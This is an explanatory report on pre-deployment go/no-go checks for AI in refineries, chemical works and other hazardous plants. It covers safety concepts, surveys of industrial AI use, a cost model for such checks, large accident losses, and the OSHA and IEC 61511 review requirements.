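# Go/no-go checks before deploying AI in safety-critical industrial operations

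## What a deployment gate is and which industrial AI systems it covers

A deployment gate is a formal decision about whether an AI system may go into use, with or without conditions. Companies that run refineries, chemical works, power stations and pipelines have long made such decisions about conventional equipment. Before a new pump or control program runs, someone with the authority to refuse it reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve it. Machine learning systems are harder to approve because they learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can tell from the design how they will respond to a plant condition that was rare in the data.

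A *go* permits one version of the system to do one task at one site, within an operating envelope (the range of inputs and plant conditions the approval covers). A *conditional go* adds limits. For example, the AI may recommend valve settings but not apply them, or it may run only while a certain alarm is in service or until a review date. Conditions help only if somebody can check them. "Operators must stay alert" is a poor condition because nobody can tell whether operators are alert on a given night.

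A *no-go* keeps the plant on its existing controls, and the AI's sponsors can return with better evidence. Refusal can also leave existing hazards in place, such as leaks that inspectors miss but the AI would have found. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives as one recognised ground for approval that the AI prevents or reduces larger risks than it brings.

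### One use at one site

People can confuse a deployment gate with an AI developer's decision to release a model, because both rest on tests. The developer decides whether a general model may go to customers. Its staff examine what the model can do, how people might misuse it and how it behaves over a wide range of tasks, mostly without knowing which plants will connect it to which equipment. At a deployment gate, the company that runs a plant decides whether a particular version of the model may do a particular job at that plant.

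A language model can answer technicians' questions from the site's manuals. If it gives a wrong answer about which valve isolates a line, someone in a furniture warehouse loses ten minutes, but a technician in an ammonia plant could open a pipe under pressure. The model and its release tests are the same in both places, but the equipment, the safeguards around it and the knowledge of the people on shift differ, and the developer has seen none of these.

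Adelard reach a similar position from the engineering side. A developer's test score covers only the AI component, and Adelard think it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in that component alone. The argument for using it therefore has to be mainly about the wider system: the sensors that feed the AI, the equipment it affects, the screens that show its output, and the people who act on that output.

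The score may not carry over to the site. A trained model tends to do best in the conditions that were most common in its training data, so its accuracy depends on how often each condition occurs at the site as well as on the range of conditions. This mix differs between plants. One plant might run steadily for most of the year and spend two days starting up. Test results also apply only to the version tested. Adelard point out that retraining can introduce new errors in areas that seem unrelated to the change. A developer's routine update can therefore undo the basis for a plant's approval.

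The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, says the central principle of health and safety law is that those who create a risk are best placed to manage it. HSE expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects safety at work. This is one of several legal duties to review a change before start-up.

The company still depends on the developer. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, wrote joint guidance with partner agencies on AI in industrial plants. They advise owners to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and let the owner switch those features off. A site's approval also cannot replace the developer's own checks, because a plant engineer cannot determine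 whether a general model would help a stranger write malicious software.

### The safety terms, with one tank as the example

Process engineers had terms for such decisions long before AI, and the gate uses them unchanged. One invented example, a terminal that fills a tank with petrol from a pipeline, is enough to introduce them.

**Operational technology** (OT) is the computers and instruments that monitor and control physical equipment. At the terminal, it consists of the gauge that measures the petrol level, the controller that reads the gauge, and the motor that closes the inlet valve. An error in OT can move a valve, whereas an error in office software usually spoils a record that someone can correct.

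A **hazard** is a state of the plant that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is a petrol level above the safe filling height. Nobody has been hurt at that point, because the petrol would still have to spill, give off vapour and meet a spark.

**Risk** combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. CISA and ASD's ACSC adopt a definition of this kind from NIST, the US standards institute. By this measure, a small spill every year and an explosion every thousand years may carry similar risk, although managers would treat them differently.

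**Functional safety** is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It includes a device that shuts a tank's inlet valve when it senses a high level, which engineers call a trip. It doesn't include the thickness of the tank wall, although that also contributes to safety.

A **protection layer** is a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence by itself, independently of the others. The trip qualifies if it has its own level sensor and its own valve. An alarm may also qualify if it gives an operator enough time to stop the pump. A second screen fed by the same gauge does not qualify, because a stuck gauge would make both screens wrong.

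The **probability of failure on demand** (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard fails when the plant needs it. Suppose the ordinary level control lets the tank rise too far once in ten years, and the trip fails on one demand in a hundred, a PFD of 0.01. The expected frequency of an overfill is then

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year,

or once in a thousand years. The multiplication is valid only if the trip's failures are independent of whatever caused the high level. It also shows how an AI can raise the risk without touching the trip. If a new AI controller filled the tank closer to its limit and called on the trip once a year, the same trip would give an overfill once in a hundred years.

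A **safety integrity level** (SIL) is a band of required reliability for a safety function, defined in IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety in electrical and programmable systems. The standard sets the bands by probability of failure on demand (PFD) for functions needed no more than about once a year, and by dangerous failures per hour for functions in more frequent or constant use.

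| Level | PFD, for functions in rare use | In words | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | fails at most 1 time in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | fails at most 1 time in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | fails at most 1 time in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

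The tank's trip, at 0.01, is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. To qualify for a level, a function needs more than a low failure count, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and verify it. These requirements are hard to meet with machine learning because there is often no full specification of the right behaviour.

**ALARP** stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". The company reduces risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test goes back to a 1949 English mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Suppose an overfill would cause harm that the company values at £20 million. At one overfill in a thousand years, the expected loss is £20,000 a year. A second independent trip with a PFD of 0.1 would cut this to £2,000, saving £360,000 over twenty years. If the trip costs £100,000, the company should fit it.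 A third such trip would save only another £36,000 over the same period, so the company could reasonably decline to fit it if it cost £1 million. British law sets no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so cases between these two need judgement.

### Four levels of authority

How much must be shown before an AI system is approved depends heavily on what it may do without human permission. Adelard distinguishes four levels: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. The AI takes action itself only at the last two.

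At the level of **information**, the AI gives operators facts or a view of the plant and leaves the interpretation to them, as when a language model finds the right page of a maintenance manual. The AI can get facts wrong, but Adelard considers omission and bias much harder to notice. For example, an operator who reads a summary of last night's alarms has no reason to suspect that one is missing. Checking other instruments gives some protection, if the operator has the time and experience to do it. A company that uses AI to handle more work with less experienced staff may be removing that protection.

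An AI gives **advice** when it suggests an action or judgement that takes effect only if a person accepts it, such as replacing a compressor bearing next week. Engineers call this advisory mode. The reasons behind a recommendation are far harder for an operator to check than a fact, which can usually be checked against another source. Operators may trust the AI too much on hard cases after seeing it do well on easy ones, or ignore a true alarm after many false ones.

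**Limited control** means that the AI acts within a narrow scope without approval for each action. For example, it might adjust the flow through one pipe, up to a fixed limit, while an operator watches and can veto. This is a form of closed-loop control because the AI's outputs act directly on the plant. The outputs are few, so engineers can list the ways they might be wrong (too high, too low, or unstable). Predicting when they will be wrong is difficult because trained models can respond sharply to small changes in their input. A little noise on a steady signal may make a valve oscillate.

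With **full autonomy**, the AI plans sequences of actions across several connected systems with little oversight. Examples would be a robot vehicle that chooses its own route to carry material around a site, or a software agent that runs a whole unit towards a production target. Adelard doubt that anyone can list all the action sequences open to such a system, let alone show which are safe. If nobody can, a monitor could react only after the plant had entered a bad state. Making the AI more capable does not solve this problem, because a more capable agent also has more possible courses of action. Adelard expect such systems to be acceptable only where every possible behaviour is harmless, as with a robot inside a sealed enclosure, and recommend that assurance work start with the levels up to limited control.

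The level depends on how the model is used. The same program for calculating the best furnace temperature gives information if it displays a trend, advice if it proposes a setting for the operator to confirm, and limited control if it writes the setting to the controller within fixed bounds. Each step up is a new use that requires a new decision, so companies often raise authority in stages. Some products work at several levels at once, such as an assistant that both answers questions and changes settings.

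The gate should cover any AI system whose output errors could change the state of the plant or weaken a safeguard, whether through a machine or through a person. This includes systems that do not act on the plant themselves. For example, a maintenance tool that wrongly reports a relief valve as sound can leave a vessel unprotected without sending a command. A tool that drafts the procedure for entering a tank is also covered, but one that drafts the canteen menu is not.

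### What industry uses now

CISA and ASD's ACSC group industrial AI by its place in the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that ranks a plant's systems from sensors and valves (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). Predictive models trained on measurements typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they are used to detect anomalies or forecast equipment failures. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise almost categorically against letting language models make safety decisions in OT, partly because these models can produce plausible but false statements.

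*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, by HSE researchers Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of actual uses. It covers 247 use cases from 14 sectors. An anonymous online survey, run mainly through LinkedIn from August to November 2024, supplied 150 of them, and HSE staff contributed the rest from their own knowledge and industry contacts. Respondents answered seven questions, most of them open, about what the AI did, what had improved, what might go wrong and how the organisation kept the system reliable. The researchers excluded another 47 entries, including duplicates, wish lists and complaints about AI.

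The researchers then sorted the cases with a language-processing program that compared each case's description with the description of each category. Health and safety management accounted for 25.9% of the cases, control of plant or equipment for 21.0%, occupational monitoring for 16.2% and maintenance for 3.6%. The remaining third matched none of the four closely enough and went into "other".

These shares are rough. The program chose the right category in 84 of 100 sampled cases. When the team reran it with finer categories, drone inspection alone had a 6.1% share, although it should be only one part of the maintenance group, whose share in the first run was 3.6%. The ranking of the larger groups is probably sound, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

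"Control of plant or equipment" includes quarry vehicles, warehouse forklifts and a device that stops the lift on a refuse lorry when a worker stands too close, so the 21% is not a count of AI running chemical processes. The category does include some closely related systems, such as models that set the fill limits of vessels dynamically and monitor for overpressure. Occupational monitoring consists largely of cameras that check protective equipment or warn when a vehicle nears a pedestrian.

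The most common use, at 25.1% under the finer scheme, was drafting health and safety documents. Respondents used generative AI to write risk assessments and procedures, and some used it to help with hazard studies and with calculating where explosive atmospheres might form. A language model that drafts a risk assessment doesn't control equipment, but if it leaves out a hazard, the omission may affect every later decision that relies on the document. One respondent put the accuracy of such documents at over 90%, did not use the tool for high-risk operations, and had managers review every output. Those conditions are sensible, and with an error rate of up to one in ten, safety depends mostly on the review.

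Respondents worried most about people and opaque models. They mentioned staff who stop checking, fading skills, alarms so frequent that operators ignore them, unsafe assessments from biased or incomplete data, new openings for cyberattack, and unpredictable behaviour outside the training conditions. They reported controls including human approval of safety-critical outputs, separate safety systems without AI, testing in controlled settings before use, continuous monitoring, automatic shutdown and outside review. Chambers and colleagues recorded organisations' answers but did not test whether the controls worked.

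The sample was also self-selected, and people who answer a LinkedIn survey about AI are more likely than others to use it. Respondents' knowledge of the technology varied widely. HSE's invitation, *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024), asked for AI that was "being trialled or used", so some cases were experiments. Although the study is good evidence that a kind of use exists, it is poor evidence of how common that use is.

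Adoption rates in newer surveys vary widely with the question and the respondents. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) draws on a survey of about 1,000 people in charge of industrial operations in 19 countries. According to RCR Wireless (2026), 61% of the organisations surveyed ran AI in live operations and 20% regarded their deployments as mature and fully scaled. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported a survey of 1,053 American safety, operations and risk professionals, 82% of whom made at least limited use of AI in their safety programmes.

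Official figures for AI use are much lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports use by 17% to 20% of all American businesses between December 2025 and May 2026, and by 37% of firms with 250 employees or more, even though the question covered any business function. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* breaks down Census data by sector and places manufacturing in the lower half. The Census sample represents all firms, most of them small, whereas Cisco sells equipment for industrial AI and surveyed people who work in industrial technology. AI use at large hazardous plants may be closer to Cisco's figure, but neither survey measures that group.

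Manufacturers report using AI that acts on equipment less than other kinds of AI. In the survey behind Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, 42% of participants used machine learning, 40% used generative or agentic AI, and 18% used robots and closed-loop systems. Parsec, a manufacturing software supplier, surveyed 1,200 industry professionals and also found that adoption was still limited in real-time operational control. Most of the AI that reaches a plant's deployment gate is therefore likely to inform or advise.

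Some AI may never reach the gate because the buyer does not know it is there. In the HSE study, 23.5% of the computer-vision cases had "don't know" as the type of AI involved. Chambers and colleagues attribute this to companies buying complete camera systems without realising what was inside. Equipment makers also increasingly build AI into ordinary industrial devices. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore tell owners to keep an inventory of every AI component in their OT and everything that relies on one.

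## Why a check before deployment matters more in hazardous plants than in offices

Companies often release software that still has errors, then correct them as users report them. This can be cheaper than searching for every error in advance, because thousands of users try more situations than a test team could invent. It works only if errors occur often enough to turn up soon, someone can see them, and correcting them is cheap and undoes the harm.

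Much office software meets these conditions. An AI system in a hazardous plant may meet none of them. A serious error can stay hidden for years until an unusual plant condition exposes it, and the first visible sign may be a fire. This difference is the reason for a deployment gate.

### An error in an office and an error in a plant

Suppose an office uses AI to draft 1,000 documents a week, and 1% of them are wrong. Each wrong document costs $100 to correct, and staff take a week to notice the problem. By then they have about ten documents to correct, which costs about $1,000. At this error rate, only about one week in 23,000 would pass without a wrong document, so staff will almost certainly have examples of the problem. They can then change the tool or stop using it.

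Now suppose an AI controller in a plant has a fault that adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $500 million. The expected loss is

0.001 × $500 million = $500,000 per year.

Nobody at the plant sees this loss build up, because in almost every year the fault causes no accident. The chance of ten years without an accident from this fault is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. For a controller without the fault, the chance is 100%, so ten clean years barely help to tell the two apart. A manager who initially put the probability of the fault at 50% would lower it only to 49.75% after those ten years.

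Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked in *Averting Catastrophe* whether luck or good protection explained why toxic chemicals and nuclear power had caused no catastrophe in the United States, despite close calls. The absence of a catastrophe is consistent with either explanation.

Engineers learn more from near misses. A fault that causes an accident once in a thousand years may set off an alarm or a trip much more often, and investigating each of these events gives engineers a chance to find it. Pooling the experience of many plants also helps, but the more plants run with the fault, the more likely an accident becomes. If 100 plants ran the same faulty controller for ten years, there would be a 63% chance of at least one accident. The accident would probably expose the fault, but a check before deployment should have prevented it.

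In JPT's *Patience in AI Development Is a Virtue*, an editorial for oil and gas engineers, Shane McArdle, chief executive of the software company Kongsberg Digital, endorses the saying "99% accurate is 100% wrong". The saying is too simple, because an accuracy figure means little without knowing how much harm an error can do before somebody corrects it. A tool that predicts bearing wear with 99% accuracy may be safe if an inspector examines every bearing anyway, but a controller that makes a thousand decisions a day with 99.9% accuracy still makes about one wrong decision a day.

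Economists have modelled when it pays to learn by using a technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers a planner who finds out whether AI is harmful by letting people use it for one period and then decides about the next. To put numbers on the idea, suppose an AI brings $1 million a year in benefits, but there is a 35% chance that it also does $4 million of damage a year. Leaving aside discounting, the first year at full use has an expected result of

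$1 million − 0.35 × $4 million = −$400,000.

By the end of that year, the planner also knows whether the damage is real. If the planner can then withdraw a harmful AI, the second year has a 65% chance of bringing $1 million and otherwise brings nothing, for an average gain of $650,000. Subtracting the first year's average loss of $400,000 leaves an average gain of $250,000 over the two years. If nobody can withdraw the AI, the second year loses another $400,000 on average, for an average total loss of $800,000.

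The gain depends on the first year revealing the damage, as well as on reversibility. At the plant described above, a year of full use would expose the fault only one time in a thousand. Gans contrasts learning by use with "lab learning", where people can discover harms without deploying the AI and so have a reason to wait. A deployment gate is a way to do lab learning for a single plant.

### The value of a gate

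A gate is worth having if the loss it can be expected to avoid is greater than its cost:

value of a gate = p × d × L − C

Here p is the chance that the AI has a serious fault, d is the chance that the gate finds such a fault, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and C is the cost of the gate, including delay. L is the expected loss from start-up until somebody would otherwise have found and removed the fault. In the office that takes a week, so L is $1,000. In the plant, the fault could last as long as the controller does. If that is ten years, L is 10 × $500,000 = $5 million.

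The table uses the same invented values of p and d for both settings, so that the effect of L is easy to see.

| Term | Office | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a serious fault | 10% | 10% |
| d, chance that the gate finds it | 50% | 50% |
| L, loss avoided | $1,000 | $5 million |
| p × d × L | $50 | $250,000 |
| C, cost of the gate | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Value of the gate | −$1,950 | +$150,000 |

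L is 5,000 times larger in the plant, partly because an accident costs so much and partly because the fault goes unnoticed for so long. The other terms differ less, and some of the differences weaken the case for the gate. C is higher in a plant because the check takes more of the engineers' time and may delay a valuable system. C also includes the benefits lost when the gate wrongly refuses a sound system. d is probably lower in the plant, since tests seldom reveal faults that appear only in rare conditions. With the figures in the table, d could fall to 20% before the plant's gate stopped paying for itself. p may be somewhat higher, because there is little training data from emergencies and other rare plant conditions.

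The average also understates what is at stake for the company. With an expected loss of $500,000 a year, the company would pay nothing for years and then possibly face a single bill of $500 million, which could bankrupt it even if it could afford $500,000 every year. It may therefore reasonably spend more on the gate than the formula suggests.

Neighbours, workers and taxpayers may also bear part of L, and a company that counts only its own share will spend too little on checks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found a similar problem in a model of an economy where each sector can switch to a promising technology that might turn out to be harmful. In the model, a sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster that year, the chance that the sector cannot then switch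 back, and the value it would lose. Sectors with more potential damage should therefore switch later, but firms that bear only part of the damage switch too early. If regulators cannot tax each sector separately, they can still improve matters by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman had harms such as disinformation and cyberattacks in mind, and they assume that society learns about these at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. But a plant's operators learn little about their own controller by waiting. The paper's result is therefore a better argument for a check that gathers evidence than for just postponing deployment.

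### How large the loss can be

A $500 million loss is not extreme for a refinery accident. In September 2022, workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, released naphtha, a flammable petroleum liquid, while draining an overfilled vessel. The vapour caught fire and killed two of them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, put the property damage at about $597 million, including loss of use. In 2018, an explosion at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, injured 36 workers and did about $550 million of damage, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported from the agency's findings. About 2,500 residents had to leave their homes for fear of an acid leak.

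The losses can be far larger offshore. The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and four million barrels of oil flowed from the well over 87 days (EPA, *Deepwater Horizon*). The civil settlement with BP was worth more than $20 billion (U.S. Department of the Interior, *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*, 2015). Brookings (2016) put BP's expected payments at $62 billion and said the total cost could be far higher.

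*100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025*, published by the insurance broker Marsh, values the 20 largest losses at between $837 million and $2.53 billion each, in 2025 prices. All 100 total about $55 billion. These figures cover property damage and clean-up but not deaths, injuries, liability claims or lost production. Lost production alone has historically cost about three times as much as the property damage, and in some claims ten times as much.

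An accident can destroy things that money cannot restore. In June 2019 a corroded pipe elbow ruptured at a refinery in Philadelphia. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into 2019 PES Fire and Explosion in Philadelphia* (2022), the plant released over 5,000 pounds of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, and the explosion threw a 38,000-pound piece of a vessel across the river. The agency estimated the damage at $750 million. Only five workers were hurt, all with minor injuries, but the owner announced within days that the refinery would close, and filed for bankruptcy a month later. About 1,100 workers lost their jobs without severance pay, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Board Report Says Ruptured Pipe Elbow Led to Philadelphia Refinery Fire* (2019).

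These accidents are evidence only about L. Marsh's list contains only the worst losses in half a century, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely such a loss is at a given plant. It also cannot be used to estimate how much risk an AI would add, since Marsh attributes 91% of the causes it identified to long-known failures such as poor inspection and maintenance. The 1-in-1,000 chance in the plant example is still an assumption, and a real gate would need an estimate for the site instead.

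### Protection layers reduce the loss but have to work

Engineers might reply that a plant relies on trips, relief valves and alarms for safety, not on its controller. If these prevent an accident whatever the AI does, an AI error will result only in some lost production.

Protection layers reduce the risk, but the 1-in-1,000 figure may already include one, as it did for the petrol tank with its trip. Adding a second, independent layer with a PFD of 0.1 would reduce the chance of an accident to 1 in 10,000 a year. L would fall to $500,000 over ten years, and p × d × L to $25,000, less than the gate's $100,000 cost. So at a plant with enough good layers, a full check of the AI may cost more than it saves. Somebody must still confirm that the layers work and do not depend on the AI, and doing so before start-up is itself a gate, though a cheaper one.

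The Toledo accident shows why the company should not take this for granted. The refinery's own hazard studies had identified overflow as a risk, but its safety instrumented systems (automatic trips) and relief valves failed to keep liquid out of the fuel gas system. The operators were a further safeguard, but they received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, about one every 12 seconds. The same vessel had begun to fill with naphtha in 2019. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the refinery's investigators recognised the warning signs at the time but assigned no action to prevent a recurrence.

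Marsh examined the causes of about 80 of the largest losses and found that 57% of the failed safeguards were management systems, such as procedures, training and inspection. Hardware accounted for about 30% and emergency controls for 13%. The sample contains only accidents, so it leaves out cases where safeguards prevented one. Still, the findings suggest a second way AI could raise the risk. A tool that plans inspections or writes procedures affects the kind of safeguard that failed most often in these accidents, so its errors could weaken the layers that the plant relies on to catch other errors.

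### Some office AI needs a gate too

Office errors can be hard to notice and can do serious harm. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a sentencing system that makes racially biased recommendations and a health screening system that performs worse for patients with dark skin. Such errors could be frequent and still go unnoticed, because a defendant cannot see what the system would have recommended for somebody else. The cost in the office example also assumes that staff notice the error within a week. If they took a year, the bill would be $52,000, and if the documents were prison sentences, no payment could give back the time served.

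AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, can make large, sudden errors. An agent with access to a company's servers could delete a database and its backups, and one that pays invoices could send a fraudster money that the bank cannot recover. An agent may also repeat an error thousands of times before anyone checks. Conventional software can fail on this scale too, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in July 2024.

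These cases are a reason not to exempt offices from checks. An agent that can empty a bank account has a large L in the formula and needs a check before deployment for the same reasons a plant controller does.

An office usually has more ways than a plant to make errors reversible. The company can keep backups where the agent cannot reach them, hold large payments for a day, or give the agent read-only access to records. Each of these measures reduces L and therefore the need for a thorough check. A plant can also restrict what its AI does, but it cannot undo a death or an explosion.

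### The cost of delay

A gate can also do harm by delaying an AI that would prevent accidents. Chambers and colleagues recorded systems that detect leaks and spills, and others that warn workers not to operate a pipeline that is under maintenance. Delaying these systems leaves the hazards they address unchanged.

This cost belongs in C, and it can be large enough to make a slow gate worse than no gate. Suppose the AI in the plant example would also remove an existing hazard that carries a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of the same $500 million accident. Each month of delay then has an expected cost of about $42,000. A gate that took one month and cost $100,000 to run would still have a net benefit of about $108,000. If it took six months, the delay alone would cost $250,000, as much as the gate was expected to save, and the plant would be $100,000 worse off.

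An AI's sponsors need evidence that it will prevent accidents, just as they need evidence that it is safe. Accidents it prevents are as hard to observe as accidents it causes. If the AI removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of an accident, ten years without one are almost no evidence that it helped, because there was a 99% chance of the same record without it.

The company can often avoid most of the delay by adding the AI to its existing safeguards instead of replacing them. If a plant keeps its leak patrols when it installs an AI leak detector, the patrols may still find leaks the detector misses, so L is small and a short check is enough. If managers later want to cut the patrols to save money, the plant needs a new decision because L would rise.

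A live trial may save time, but it can cause harm as irreversible as in normal service. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Habli and McDermid, the system misclassified her and her path, and by the time it predicted a crash, it could no longer avoid one. US investigators named the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

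Delay can also have a commercial benefit, because AI improves quickly and a plant that builds its systems around one model may find it expensive to change. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this choice for companies in general and finds no rule that favours either speed or waiting. Early deployment makes sense if the current gains are large and the system can take advantage of later models, while waiting makes sense if keeping options open is valuable and a pilot would teach the company little that it could reuse. A three-month delay may therefore cost a plant less than three months of lost benefits if the company would otherwise have tied itself to a model that was soon out of date.

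### When an office tool affects the plant

The contrast between offices and plants disappears when an office tool produces documents that the plant depends on. Chambers and colleagues found cases of AI drafting health and safety documents, and a significant share of those cases came from the chemicals sector.

Suppose the 1,000 weekly documents in the office example include risk assessments for a chemical works. Of the ten wrong documents, nine might contain a wrong date or a garbled sentence and cost $100 each to correct. The tenth might leave out the possibility that a vessel overfills. If the reviewer misses the omission, the company may never fit a trip to that vessel. The error then has the plant's L rather than the office's, even though nobody connected the AI to any equipment.

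Habli and McDermid compare several ways of deciding which AI harms safety engineers should deal with. The approach they find most promising focuses on physical, psychological and environmental harm, and treats other AI failures as possible direct or indirect causes of it. This approach would cover the drafting tool. Taken literally, it would also cover almost any other office program, since almost any can contribute to an accident somehow. A plant can keep the list of tools to check short by leaving out those whose errors somebody would probably catch before they affected the equipment or a safeguard.

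Whether an AI system needs a check before deployment depends more on how bad the consequences of an error could be, and whether anyone could reverse them, than on the sector. The need for a check can therefore vary within one company. A refinery can let a model forecast its electricity bill and correct the forecasts as it goes along. It should check the agent that pays its suppliers and the tool that drafts its risk assessments before using either, even though all three run in the same office.

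## What laws, regulators and standards already require before start-up

Governments and engineering bodies required checks before start-up long before anyone proposed using AI in a plant. As of December 2026, the requirements for AI in a refinery or chemical works still come mainly from these older checks. The European Union's duties for high-risk AI do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and much of what governments have published on industrial AI is only advice.

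### The American pre-startup safety review

In the United States, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a federal regulation enforced by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires employers to complete a pre-startup safety review before highly hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified process. The rule covers processes with at least a set quantity of certain listed chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. It exempts oil and gas drilling and most flammable liquids stored in unpressurised tanks, so it probably doesn't cover the petrol tank described earlier.

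The employer must confirm that:

- the construction and equipment match the design specifications;
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place;
- a new facility has had a process hazard analysis (a structured study of what could go wrong) and the employer has dealt with its recommendations, or a modified facility has been through management of change;
- everyone who operates the process has completed their training.

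A parallel federal rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller, has almost the same list for "stationary sources", the sites covered by environmental law. Neither list specifies who must do the review. The California Labor Code's *Section 7863* requires reviews in that state to include knowledgeable operating employees.

A modification triggers the review if it is significant enough to change the process safety information, which is the plant's written record of its chemicals, technology and equipment. The record includes the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure and flow, the piping and instrument diagrams, the design basis of the relief valves, and the interlocks.

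Whether an AI triggers the review therefore depends on what it changes in that record. If an AI chooses a furnace's temperature, and engineers raise the upper safe limit to let it run the furnace hotter or add a sensor for it to the diagrams, the record changes and the plant needs a review. If the AI only sends temperature settings to the existing controller, within the existing limits, the record may stay the same. The federal rule may then require no review, even if the AI holds the furnace just below its limit all day and operators seldom ran it that hot.

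The management-of-change requirements in the same rule apply more widely, covering changes in process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last, and who has to authorise it. The employer must also train the affected staff before the changed part of the process starts up. The furnace AI is covered as a change in technology. An AI that only gives advice can also be covered, because telling operators to follow its advice changes their procedures.

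### How an AI change can pass as a software update

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that satisfies the design specification. This works well for pumps because any pump that meets the specified flow, pressure and materials will behave much like the old one.

A trained model's specification may list only its inputs, its outputs and the accuracy it must reach on a test set. A retrained model can meet that specification and still respond differently from the original to a plant condition that is rare in the test set. An engineer could therefore classify the retrained model as a replacement in kind in good faith, and nobody would review it.

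OSHA's non-binding guidance, published with the rule, mentions computer program revisions as an example of an equipment change, so a company would find it hard to argue that software as such is exempt. It is less clear which revisions count as replacements in kind. The guidance was written for conventional programs, where a programmer can list the lines that changed. Retraining can alter every numerical weight in a model at once, so a reviewer would learn nothing about the model's behaviour from a list of the differences.

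An update may also bypass the engineers who run management of change. The IT department might install it with the month's security patches, or a supplier might replace a model on its own servers without anyone at the site doing anything. The employer must finish the pre-startup review before chemicals enter the process, but a plant can load new software while it is running, with the chemicals already inside, so there is no start-up to prompt the required review.

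### The functional safety assessment in IEC 61511

IEC 61511 applies the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, to the process industries. It covers automatic trips, formally called safety instrumented systems. IEC 61511 requires a functional safety assessment, in which a team judges from evidence whether the trips provide the protection the plant needs.

The standard describes five stages for this assessment: after the hazard analysis, after design, after installation and validation, after some experience of operation, and after a modification. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from a control-system supplier, identifies the third stage as the minimum before start-up. At that stage the team checks that the company has resolved the recommendations from the hazard analysis, that the trips match their safety requirements and have passed validation, and that procedures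 and training are complete. This assessment overlaps with the American review, but it has a narrower subject and its team must include someone from outside the project.

That person must be senior, competent and not part of the project's design team. The rest of the team must supply the technical and operating expertise the application needs, which would have to include machine learning expertise for a trip that used it. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises, from at least an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4.

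An AI inside a trip (an automatic safety shutdown) has to meet all of IEC 61508, and few could. The standard advises against using AI even for the limited task of correcting faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. AI is more likely to be used in the ordinary control system, with a conventional trip as backup. The assessment team may then not examine the AI at all, because it is assessing only the trip.

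The AI can still invalidate the assessment if it causes more demands on the trip than the old controller did, as in the petrol tank example. Under IEC 61511, unless engineers built the ordinary control system to the standard, the hazard analysis must assume that it causes at least 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. A supplier therefore can't reduce the need for a trip by claiming that its AI almost never fails. But an AI controller could fail much more often than this minimum. The standard also requires the site to compare the actual number of demands on the trip with the assumed number, but the site can do this only after start-up.

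Regulators use IEC 61511 as a benchmark, although it is not a law. The American rule requires employers to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and companies often cite the standard to show this. In Britain, HSE's *Discipline guidance* for inspectors of major-hazard sites says that a site with control systems older than the appropriate standards should review them against IEC 61511 and identify any shortfalls.

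### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024, the European Union's general law on AI, applies its strictest product rules to systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed those rules and narrowed the high-risk class.

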